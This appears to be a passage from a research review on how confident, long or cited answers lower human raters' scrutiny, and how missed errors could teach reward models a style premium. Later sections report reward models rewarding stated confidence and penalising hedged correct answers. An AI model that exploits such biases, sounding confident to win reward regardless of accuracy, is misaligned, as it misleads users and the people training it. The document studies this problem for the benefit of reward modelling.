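Crowd workers seem to treat bad English as a sign of inaccuracy. In Wu and Aji's overall ratings, grammar mistakes lowered the crowd's score for a long answer by 76 points, slightly more than several major factual errors did. When the workers judged accuracy alone, long answers with grammar mistakes scored 1015, about 15 points below the implied score for long answers with major factual errors, even though every fact in the ungrammatical answers was correct. The experts, in contrast, rated the ungrammatical answers more than 200 points higher overall than those with major errors.

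If clumsy English makes true claims look false, fluency might also hide factual errors. Wu and Aji's experiment couldn't test this, because none of the answers combined language mistakes with factual errors. Testing it would require planting the same factual error in fluent and clumsy text and comparing how often people flagged it. The closest result is about vocabulary. Hosking and colleagues found that complex language did not reduce error reports the way an assertive tone did.

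In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), professional-sounding answers fooled programmers fairly often. The researchers asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. They found incorrect information in 52% of its answers and unnecessary text in 77%. In a larger sample of 2,000 questions, ChatGPT's answers were more formal than human answers and used more words that express confidence or influence.

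Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, then judged answers to some of these questions. For each question, they saw ChatGPT's answer and a human one in random order. They could search the web and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes, enough for about five questions.

The programmers missed wrong answers 39% of the time. When asked why, seven said the explanations had seemed logical and insightful, or the solutions comprehensive and easy to read. Six blamed their lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missed errors. Two mentioned how well ChatGPT imitated a human answer.

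The programmers missed these errors even though they had tools for checking, but the study does not show how many of the misses were due to style. Nobody saw the same errors in plainer writing, so there is no figure to compare with the 39%. The programmers' explanations for what they overlooked are guesses made afterwards. They also correctly identified the ChatGPT answer about 81% of the time, so their opinion of ChatGPT could have affected their judgements.

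The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so a random choice among its answers would have produced a wrong one about 63% of the time, which makes the 77% less striking than it sounds. Ten of the twelve programmers named correctness as a main reason for their preferences, though, which suggests that they usually chose wrong answers because they missed the errors, not because they valued good writing above accuracy.

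### Citations

A citation can help readers find an error because it shows them where to check. But readers may also take its presence as a sign that someone has already checked.

Votes from a public website suggest that people reward the presence of citations more than their content. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 votes from users who put a question to two anonymous AI models with web search and chose the better answer. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, an AI model compared each claim with the page it cited. In a statistical model that predicts votes from the differences between two answers, a positive coefficient means that a feature goes with more wins. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

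Users probably did not open many of the links, or they would have favoured supporting citations more clearly. But these votes don't show that anyone missed a factual error, because a claim can be true even if the page cited for it is irrelevant. Miroyan and colleagues also stress that their analysis is correlational. Answers with many citations may cover more ground, and longer answers win more votes on the site anyway. Answers that cited Wikipedia, though, tended to win fewer votes. Miroyan and colleagues think this may be because its articles are often too broad or not recent enough for the question.

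In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) assigned citations at random, so that differences in trust could not come from better-researched answers. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot any ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each group's answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links from a web search on the answer itself, while others saw unrelated links taken from earlier participants' questions.

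Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, although random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants hovered over citations to see the web address for fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, but when they did check random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. The study measured trust without recording which answers were wrong, so it cannot show whether citations led people to miss errors.

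Good sources had the opposite effect in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links raised $d'$ by about 0.5, because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The links were all real and relevant, and tended to give accurate information. People clicked on at least one link in about a quarter of the cases where they could. They were right 60% of the time when they clicked, compared with 49% when they didn't. This difference may be because more careful people clicked more, but 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answers when the sources contradicted them.

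None of these studies attached irrelevant citations to answers known to be wrong, so they don't show whether citations can hide an error. If citations do hide errors, the effect may be small. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested source and confidence indicators on 5,151 people in *When Should I Trust This?*, using chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The indicators had a small effect on how people judged the answers, and it disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct, which raters of preference data usually aren't told.

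### Layout

Layout has the least evidence. Research on people has mostly measured whether they like formatted text, and even that preference can be weak. In a small comparison in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), two annotators chose the formatted version of the same content only 57% of the time. Kabir and colleagues gave the ChatGPT and human answers the same fonts and code formatting, so neither can explain why programmers missed errors in ChatGPT's answers. Five of the twelve programmers still named the format or look of an answer as a reason for preferring it.

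No experiment appears to have compared how many planted errors people catch in plain prose and in a formatted version of the same text. Bullet points might make a false claim easier to spot by separating it from the others, but they also leave out much of the connecting text where a reader could notice that one claim does not follow from another.

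## Why would style lower a rater's scrutiny?

A rater might doubt a confident, long or polished answer less than a plain one for at least four reasons. Checking facts takes time, so raters may rely on style instead. A good impression of the whole answer may make them lenient about its accuracy. Text that is easy to read may feel more true. People also often sound confident because they know the answer, so it can be sensible to doubt a confident answer less.

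No experiment appears to have compared all four, but the definitions of sensitivity and criterion suggest what each would do.

| Explanation | What style does | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | Influences which answers the rater checks | Lower sensitivity for answers the rater doesn't check |
| Overall impression | Makes the whole answer seem better or worse | Higher criterion for appealing answers |
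| Ease of reading | Makes claims feel true | Higher criterion, plus lower sensitivity if easy text also discourages thought |
| Confidence as evidence | Suggests that the answer is right | Higher criterion, plus lower sensitivity if the rater also stops checking |

### The cost of checking

A rater notices an answer's tone by reading it, but may need a web search to check a date. For this reason, Hosking and colleagues expected raters to take shortcuts, judging answers more by qualities such as fluency than by factual accuracy. When several workers marked errors in the same outputs, they agreed least about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals. Some workers may have looked facts up while others didn't, although workers who all checked could also disagree.

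Suppose a rater flags 90% of flawed answers and 5% of sound ones when checking, but 20% of both when guessing. If the rater checks half of the hedged answers and a fifth of the confident ones, and guesses on the rest, the hit rate is 55% for hedged answers and 34% for confident ones. The false alarm rate is 12.5% for hedged answers and 17% for confident ones. Sensitivity is therefore lower for confident answers, with a $d'$ of 0.5 compared with 1.3 for hedged ones.

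The effect is different if the rater passes every unchecked answer instead of guessing. Confident answers then have a lower false-alarm rate (1% instead of 2.5%), a higher criterion (1.6 instead of 1.0), and only a moderately lower $d'$ (1.4 instead of 1.8). Skipped checks, not just reluctance to report errors, can therefore raise the measured criterion.

The best evidence that tone affects checking comes from the medical questions in Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment, where people reported searching the web more often after a hedged answer than after an unhedged one. But Hosking and colleagues' workers also overlooked more repetition in assertive outputs, which they could have found just by reading carefully, so the effort of searching can't be the whole explanation.

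Reporting an error can take effort too. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. Each person saw ten tables, and the analysis used the last seven, in which four figures were wrong. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong.

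This extra step made people flag fewer wrong figures and fewer right ones, as a higher criterion would. Their overall accuracy was similar, at 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for other factors. The typing requirement applied to every figure, though, so it can't explain why raters would favour one style over another.

A bonus for accuracy made no difference, though it should have helped if participants were simply saving effort. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best. The bonus was also just £0.75 and went only to the most accurate 10%.

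### A good impression of the whole answer

In psychology, the "halo effect" is the tendency of an overall impression to influence judgements of specific qualities. Hosking and colleagues found signs of one in a test they included partly to check whether workers were paying attention. They showed some prompts with an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Workers scored these mismatched answers lower overall than the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time.

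The workers who marked errors were right to report that the mismatched answers were irrelevant and inconsistent with the request. But they also marked these answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than answers shown with the right prompt. A model's answers should be about equally accurate whichever prompt they appear with. The instructions told workers to judge facts "regardless of what the request said", and that a correct but irrelevant answer should pass on both factuality and contradiction.

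Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers who formed a bad first impression of an answer expected it to contain more errors. Some workers may instead have misunderstood the categories. If the prompt describes a lamp and the answer describes a kettle, a worker might call the answer false because it is false about the lamp. Such a misunderstanding doesn't explain as easily why workers also reported more self-contradictions, which don't depend on the prompt.

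The mismatch did not increase reports of repetition, refusal or bad formatting. A reader can usually see whether an answer repeats itself or refuses the task, so impressions may matter most when an error is harder to confirm.

Wu and Aji's crowd workers gave correct answers with bad grammar low marks for accuracy, as a halo effect would predict. This shows that a bad impression can lead to false alarms. For a halo effect to hide errors, a good impression must also make raters flag fewer flawed answers. If it lowered suspicion of flawed and sound answers alike, only the raters' criterion would change, meaning how much suspicion they need before they call an answer wrong.

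Hosking and colleagues' results for complex language fit a halo effect less well. Instructions to sound assertive and to use complex language both slightly raised workers' opinion of an output's quality, but only the assertive outputs got fewer flags for factual errors than the baseline. If higher perceived quality made workers overlook errors, both kinds of output should have got fewer flags, so an assertive tone probably does more than make a good impression.

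### Text that is easy to read

People tend to judge a statement as more true if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A common explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to take in, and that people treat this ease, known as processing fluency, as a sign of truth. If so, anything else that makes text easier to read should also make it more believable.

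Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested this by changing the colour of text. They showed 229 students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, some in easy-to-read colours such as blue and red, and others in fainter ones such as yellow and light blue. Students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the fainter ones about as often as chance. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with roughly half a standard deviation for repeating a statement.

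Even this small effect may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies using statements in high-contrast and low-contrast text. People read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often. Sudden switches between low and high contrast, which an earlier study had found to matter, made no difference either. After combining their results with published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

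If easy text simply feels more true, it should raise the criterion, because raters would be less suspicious of both true and false claims. A stronger theory is that hard-to-read text makes people think more carefully. Easy text would then lower sensitivity, and developers might help raters by making answers harder to read.

The best-known evidence for that theory comes from *Overcoming Intuition* (Alter et al., 2007), in which 40 Princeton students attempted three maths problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who read the problems in small, faint italics solved 2.45 on average, compared with 1.90 for those who read them in normal type.

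This result did not hold up. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 people. People solved an average of 1.43 problems with normal type and 1.42 with hard-to-read type. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of hard-to-read type ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more. In the studies that measured time, people took about 53 seconds with hard-to-read type instead of 50, but did no better.

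The original difference came entirely from one of the three problems, which 16 of 20 students solved in faint type and 4 of 20 in normal type. Meyer and colleagues report that half of 300 other Princeton students solved it, so the students who saw normal type in the original experiment probably did unusually badly by chance.

Alter and colleagues also reported that hard-to-read type helped people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) tried to repeat this in *Many Labs 2* and found an effect of −0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 in the original, according to FORRT's record of *Overcoming intuition* in an online atlas of replications. In *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020) found no benefit either, whether or not people were good with numbers.

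The closest of these tasks to checking an AI's answer is a trick question that asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, when it was actually Noah. Song and Schwarz reported in 2008 that people noticed the mistake more often in hard-to-read type, but Meyer and Frederick failed to replicate this.

Some results are more favourable. Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample*, report that hard-to-read type made people's choices depend less on how the options were worded, although they found no reliable effect across four such problems. Meyer and colleagues add that several groups have found that hard-to-read type benefits memory. Neither finding implies that it helps people notice factual errors.

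Ease of reading also doesn't explain the effects of style very well. The confident and hedged explanations in Park and colleagues' experiment differed by only a few words, so one can't have been much easier to read than the other. Long explanations take more effort to read than short ones, yet people accept them more readily. Simple language should be easier to read than complex language, but the workers in Hosking and colleagues' study flagged factual errors at similar rates in both. Ease of reading may help explain why people distrust clumsy English, but it probably explains little of the effect of tone or length.

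### Confidence as evidence

If one friend says a shop is "definitely" open and another says it "might be", most people would believe the first, because friends usually have a good reason when they say "definitely". Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, the assumption that a confident person knows more and is right more often.

In three experiments, Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser gave moderate probabilities that roughly matched how often the stocks rose, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. Confidence also affected how knowledgeable they thought an adviser was and, in the third experiment,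 how many correct predictions they thought the adviser had made.

The assumption would affect raters in a similar way, although the students were choosing an adviser rather than looking for errors, and a high probability is not quite the same as a confident tone. The assumption can also be reasonable. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and sounds confident in 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Then 11% of the confident answers are wrong, compared with 43% of the hedged ones.

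A rater should therefore need more suspicion before flagging a confident answer, even without checking anything. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, signal detection theory gives the criterion that leads to the most correct judgements:

$$c = \frac{\ln(n_{\text{sound}}/n_{\text{flawed}})}{d'}$$

Here $n_{\text{sound}}$ and $n_{\text{flawed}}$ are the numbers of sound and flawed answers with a given tone. The ratio of sound to flawed answers is 8 to 1 for confident answers and about 1.3 to 1 for hedged ones. For a rater with a $d'$ of 1.7, the best criterion is about 1.2 for confident answers and 0.2 for hedged ones. A rater who uses a higher criterion for confident answers is therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

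Scrutinizing confident answers less becomes a mistake if the model starts to sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong. In the example, 20% of confident answers would then be wrong, and the best criterion would be about 0.8. A rater who kept the old criterion would catch 35% of the errors instead of 51%. The rater might not notice, because the old criterion would also produce fewer false alarms, so the share of correct judgements would fall only from 86.4% to 85.6%.

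It is unclear how quickly raters adjust when a source becomes less reliable. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the first three figures were either all correct or all incorrect, which made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven. People may have had fixed opinions about AI, or judged each figure on its own. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people who saw first-person hedges on some answers seem to have become more careful with the unhedged ones too.

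Raters don't check everything because checking takes effort, and the confidence heuristic explains why they would skip the confident answers. This combination is probably the best explanation for the effect of tone, since it also accounts for the extra searches in the medical experiment. It predicts both a higher criterion and lower sensitivity, which may be partly why the two are hard to separate in experiments.

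### Which raters should style affect most?

Raters who know little about a subject have the most reason to rely on tone. Their $d'$ is smaller, and because the formula above divides by $d'$, the best criteria for confident and hedged answers are further apart. The table applies the formula to the same 1,000 answers, before the model's tone stops tracking its accuracy.

| Rater | Hedged, flawed answers flagged | Hedged, sound answers flagged | Confident, flawed answers flagged | Confident, sound answers flagged |
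|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the subject ($d'$ = 1.7) | 75% | 15% | 35% | 2% |
| Barely knows it ($d'$ = 0.5) | 37% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The second rater should pass every confident answer, because the tone is better evidence than anything the rater can see in the content. Real raters don't calculate this, but the example shows how style could hide errors from people who reason sensibly.

Wu and Aji's crowd workers fit this pattern better than the programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study. The crowd workers gave more weight to length than to major errors. Among the programmers, familiarity with a topic had no significant relation to the errors they missed, but the study included only twelve of them.

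Beck and colleagues did not vary style, but their results show how much spotting errors depends on knowledge. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. They also rejected correct figures that they didn't understand. For one company, people had to know about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to recognise that the figure was right, and only 21% accepted it. Telling raters who lack this knowledge to be more suspicious would make them reject more correct figures.

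Attitudes to AI seem to affect the criterion more than sensitivity. About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on AI and automation a week before the task. The more sceptical participants missed fewer wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones. They were more accurate overall, and the pattern remained after controlling for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

As in the medical experiment, extra suspicion helped partly because the AI was so often wrong. When four of seven figures are wrong, suspicion helps if it raises the hit rate by more than three quarters as much as it raises the false alarm rate. If only one figure in ten were wrong, it would have to raise the hit rate by more than nine times as much as the false alarm rate.

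Ordinary crowd workers may be fairly lenient, because the participants who had not taken the survey missed errors about as often as those with favourable views of AI. Beck and colleagues warn that AI researchers, who tend to like AI, may also overlook errors when they evaluate systems.

*In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) reports that crowd workers who checked political claims also overrated their truthfulness, with signs that liking the speaker played a part. Asking workers for evidence does not guarantee that they will use it. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), workers had to give a web page to support each judgement. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), a later study of claims about COVID-19, judgements tended to be slightly more accurate when workers' written justifications included text copied from the page they cited. Workers who didn't copy anything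 may have judged by what sounded plausible, or clear evidence may have been harder to find for the claims they were given.

Choosing raters who enjoy thinking hard may not help. In Price and Stone's third experiment, the students who most enjoyed thinking hard seemed, if anything, to prefer the overconfident adviser more strongly than the other students did.

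## How does a missed error become a reward for style?

Raters usually mark an answer down when they notice a mistake in it. If they notice fewer mistakes in confident answers, as the experiments on tone suggest, then confident wrong answers will score higher than hedged wrong ones, even when raters don't prefer confident writing. A reward model trained on these scores may then give confident answers higher scores in general. It is hard to show that this has happened in real preference data, because raters who simply like confident writing would produce similar scores. Most of the published evidence either shows that raters like confident writing or can't distinguish that preference from missed errors.

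### From flags to scores

Suppose an answer has quality $q$, and a rater who flags an error in it takes off $a$ points. For answers in style $s$, raters flag a share $h(s)$ of the flawed ones (the hit rate) and a share $f(s)$ of the sound ones (the false alarm rate). The expected scores are:

$$\text{wrong answer: } q - a\,h(s) \qquad\qquad \text{right answer: } q - a\,f(s)$$

Suppose flagging an answer lowers its score by one point from $q$, and a confident tone lowers the hit rate from 0.5 to 0.3 while the false alarm rate stays at 0.1. On average, a wrong answer then scores $q - 0.5$ in a plain tone and $q - 0.3$ in a confident one, so the confident tone raises its score by 0.2 points. A right answer averages $q - 0.1$ in either tone.

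Developers usually connect scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(\text{rater prefers answer 1}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

One point is therefore one unit of log-odds. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that many developers assume, often without realizing it, that human raters behave this way.

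Two plain wrong answers of equal quality should each win half the time. If one is confident, it has a lead of 0.2 and wins about 55% of the time (54.6% when working through every combination of flags instead of averaging them first). Against a plain right answer, a plain wrong answer wins about 40% of the time and a confident wrong one about 45%.

Raters who like confident writing add some bonus $t$ to every confident answer, right or wrong. If a confident tone lowers the hit rate by $\Delta h$ and the false alarm rate by $\Delta f$, its total effect is:

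$$\text{wrong answers gain } t + a\,\Delta h \qquad\qquad \text{right answers gain } t + a\,\Delta f$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the taste and leaves $a(\Delta h - \Delta f)$. Hidden errors therefore show up as a style premium that is larger on wrong answers than on right ones. The table shows four ways for a wrong answer to gain 0.2 points. The last two rows use the hypothetical raters from the first section, who became either more reluctant to flag errors or less able to see them.

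| What a confident tone does | Flawed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Wrong answers gain | Right answers gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleases raters | 50% → 50% | 10% → 10% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lowers only the hit rate | 50% → 30% | 10% → 10% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Raises the criterion | 80% → 60% | 20% → 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Lowers sensitivity | 80% → 60% | 20% → 40% | 0.20 | −0.20 |

A style can hide errors without helping wrong answers more than right ones. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, adding an explanation to an answer without sources reduced objections to right answers even more than objections to wrong ones. In preference data, the explanations would have helped right answers more, even though they hid some errors. Raters may also penalize a confident error more heavily when they catch it. If the share of errors caught fell from 0.5 to 0.3 while the penalty for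 each rose from 1 point to 1.67, the average penalty would stay at about 0.5 points, and wrong answers would gain nothing from the style.

Wu and Aji's crowd ratings show no sign that length hid errors. If it had, long answers would probably have had a larger lead over short ones when both contained factual errors. Their lead was smaller in that case, averaging 80 Elo points, compared with 121 when both were correct. The crowd seems to have simply preferred longer answers, although it noticed so few errors that length could have hidden few more.

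### What a reward model can learn from the choices

A reward model that recognised wrong answers perfectly could learn that confidence helps only those answers. If it couldn't recognise them at all, it could learn only the average effect of confidence, and would give every confident answer the same bonus, including the right ones. In the example, that bonus is 0.04 points when a fifth of the answers are wrong and 0.1 when half are.

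When raters miss errors, the reward model can learn what looks like a simple preference for a style. If it favours confident wording equally on right and wrong answers, the raters may have liked confidence or may have overlooked errors. To tell which, one would need the raters' own choices on answers whose correctness is known.

Actual reward models fall somewhere between these extremes. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested them on factual accuracy by mixing ordinary answers with answers from models told to make subtle factual errors. Reward models picked the accurate answer least often when all the wrong ones were ordinary mistakes, so they may be worst at recognising ordinary errors, the kind that matters most in training.

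### What a factual error costs

Style can raise an answer's score by hiding errors only if raters would otherwise have caught those errors and lowered the score for them. Hosking and colleagues provide some evidence on this from the experiment in which one group marked errors and another rated overall quality. They predicted the quality scores from ten types of error using Lasso regression, a form of linear regression that sets weak effects to zero. The weight on each type is the expected drop in score when an output contains that type of error.

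Six of the ten error types had some weight in the regression. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much less weight than refusals. The other four types, which included harmful content and bad grammar, had no weight, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs, so the regression is weak evidence of how much raters mind them.

The low weight on factual errors doesn't show whether raters missed the errors or didn't mind them. If a fifth of the raters notice an error and take off a full point, the average score drops by 0.2, just as it would if all of them noticed it and took off 0.2 points. The error labels in the regression also come from crowdworkers, so outputs whose errors they missed count as error-free.

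Overall scores from the group that marked errors correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than scores from people who had not looked for errors. Inattention may partly explain why errors have little weight in overall scores. However, a halo effect could also raise the correlation, even if the raters who marked errors took no extra care.

In the later experiment on tone, quality scores correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness ratings. Missed factual errors can explain very little of this, because the assertive tone lowered the share of outputs flagged for factual errors by only about 2 percentage points. Even if each flag lowered an output's score by a full point on the five-point scale, the missing flags would raise the average score of assertive outputs by only 0.02 points. Most of the correlation must come from raters preferring assertive writing or from good answers tending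 to sound confident, and Hosking and colleagues say they can't easily determine which.

The effect on wrong outputs would be larger. If the true hit rates for the two tones were the highest possible ones, 21% and 9%, a wrong output would gain about 0.12 points by sounding assertive. The gain is small because the workers caught few errors in any tone.

### Hedges in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied how people respond to hedges and boosters (expressions of uncertainty and confidence), then looked for the same pattern in preference data. They asked 25 people to imagine playing a trivia game with an AI helper. For each of 106 questions about capital cities, participants saw only the opening words of the AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on 89% of the replies with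 boosters, 86% of the plain ones and 10% of the hedged ones.

Nobody in this study saw an answer, so it measures how tone affects the decision to check, not the ability to spot errors. The result suggests that hedges prompt checks and that plain statements discourage them almost as much as boosters do. If checking always revealed any error present, people would catch about 90% of errors in hedged answers and 10–15% in plain or boosted ones. In preference data, hidden errors would then mainly penalize hedged answers, with little or no extra reward for boosters.

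Three further groups saw complete answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had chosen correctly. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. In one group, Marvin always used boosters with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, and people chose correctly 97% of the time. In another, Marvin gave five wrong answers with boosters during the first 20 rounds, and people relied on these 73% of the time. They chose correctly in 76% of the early rounds and in only 86% of the later ones, even though Marvin's tone was reliable again by then.

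A group that saw five correct but hedged answers recovered completely, from 66% to 98%. So misplaced confidence seems to do more lasting harm than misplaced doubt, though each group had only about 25 people and Zhou and colleagues excluded the worst-performing fifth.

They then counted hedges and boosters in four datasets used to train a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Three of the datasets came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the fourth was synthetic.

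| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Boosters | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Boosters (words that express certainty) and hedges (words that express uncertainty) were both slightly but significantly more common in rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than those with boosters. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than those with boosters. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not towards certainty.

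Based on the Marvin experiment, we would expect a penalty on hedges if hedges led raters to find more errors. But the penalty would also appear if raters just found hedging annoying, or if they judged accuracy perfectly, because hedged answers are wrong more often. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models with multiple-choice questions, 32% of the answers with hedges were right, compared with 53% of those with boosters. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) likewise reports that 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. The preference datasets don't record which answers were correct, so we can't use them to tell these explanations apart.

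The figures for boosters are slightly more informative. If boosters hid many errors that raters would have caught in plain wording, they should have been more common in the chosen texts than in the rejected ones. They weren't, so either this effect is small or raters dislike boosters enough to outweigh it.

The reward model's scores differed much more than the raters' choices. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capitals, each followed by only the opening words of a reply. Its scores averaged 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for those with boosters and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged openings means raters would choose the plain reply 99.7% of the time. This seems a huge exaggeration of a 9% difference, but the training data included no comparisons of replies that stop before the answer, so the model's scores for them may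 mean little. Later tests of the same reward model on complete answers found a much weaker preference.

### Reward models and hedged answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran those later tests in *One Bias After Another*. They examined five reward models, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2. They used four sets of questions on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge to compare direct answers ("The answer is...") with the same answers preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

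A reward model should prefer a right answer to a wrong one even if the right answer is hedged. But hedging the right answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The detailed results imply a fall from about 66% to 44%, which is worse than guessing. On mathematics questions, the top-ranked model, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored the hedged right answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

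The models also gave direct wording higher scores when both responses gave the same answer. The table averages the results over the four sets of questions. The third column includes only questions where the model had already scored the right answer above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Preferred direct wording, wrong answers | Preferred direct wording, right answers | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged |
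|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 66% | 70% | 9 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 95% | 99% | 31 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 87% | 97% | 23 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 74% | 95% | 23 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 95% | 98% | 27 points |

The OpenAssistant model, the one Zhou and colleagues tested, had the weakest preference of the five. It also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an average accuracy of about 50%, so it had less accuracy to lose.

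In all 20 combinations of model and question set, the preference for direct wording was at least slightly stronger on right answers than on wrong ones, so none of the models shows the sign of hidden errors. This suggests that the preference reflects taste, with some sensible adjustment for whether the answer is correct. On one set of questions with plausible wrong options, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 63% of the time, as a good reward model should.

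But as the earlier example showed, a reward model can learn such a preference from raters who missed errors. Some of the relevant raters may also have been AI models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the data behind three of these reward models, which combined human and AI judgements, and considers AI the more reliable judge for mathematics and code. AI graders may have different preferences from people. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three AI graders favoured answers that stressed concrete structures over flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to favour the opposite. That feature is broader than hedging, but it is a reason not to blame human raters for everything a reward model penalises.

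Reward models also give higher rewards to answers that state high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from an earlier version of RewardBench and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end. When they compared identical answers with confidence scores of 7–10 and 0–3, reward models consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher reward. This held for both the better and the worse answer of each pair, as expected if the models reward stated confidence regardless of answer quality.

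Preference datasets rarely contain answers with numerical confidence scores, so raters' missed errors are unlikely to have directly caused the reward models' preference for high scores. The models probably generalised from other wording. When Leng and colleagues attached a low score to the better answer and a high score to the worse one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than before.

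### How little biased data is enough?

A small bias in preference data can matter if reward models learn it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how many biased examples it takes to make a reward model favour formatted answers. They first removed every answer containing the format being tested from a preference dataset. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in bold text or a list, always labelling the formatted version as better.

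| Biased pairs added | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% of the data | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

So a few hundred pairs were enough to create a strong preference. The tests used 200 pairs for each format, and the two answers in each pair differed only in formatting. The results therefore show a preference for formatting but provide no evidence about errors.

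The experiment's conditions were also ideal for learning the bias, since the formatted answer won every added pair and no other examples in the data contradicted the pattern. If a style only hides some errors, it will win slightly more often than it loses. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the answers were wrong, confident answers would win about 51% of comparisons with plain ones. A reward model that fitted this data well would learn a bonus of 0.04 points for confidence, however many pairs it saw. Zhang and colleagues show that reward models learn quickly from consistent examples of a style winning, but not that they exaggerate a weak tendency.

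There is some evidence that reward models exaggerate the stylistic preferences in ordinary training data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train several popular reward models. When only one of two answers used jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. They then rewrote answers to add jargon, keeping the content as similar as they could, and compared the judgements of four reward models with those of people. The models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs. Across jargon, length, lists, flattery and vagueness, the presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

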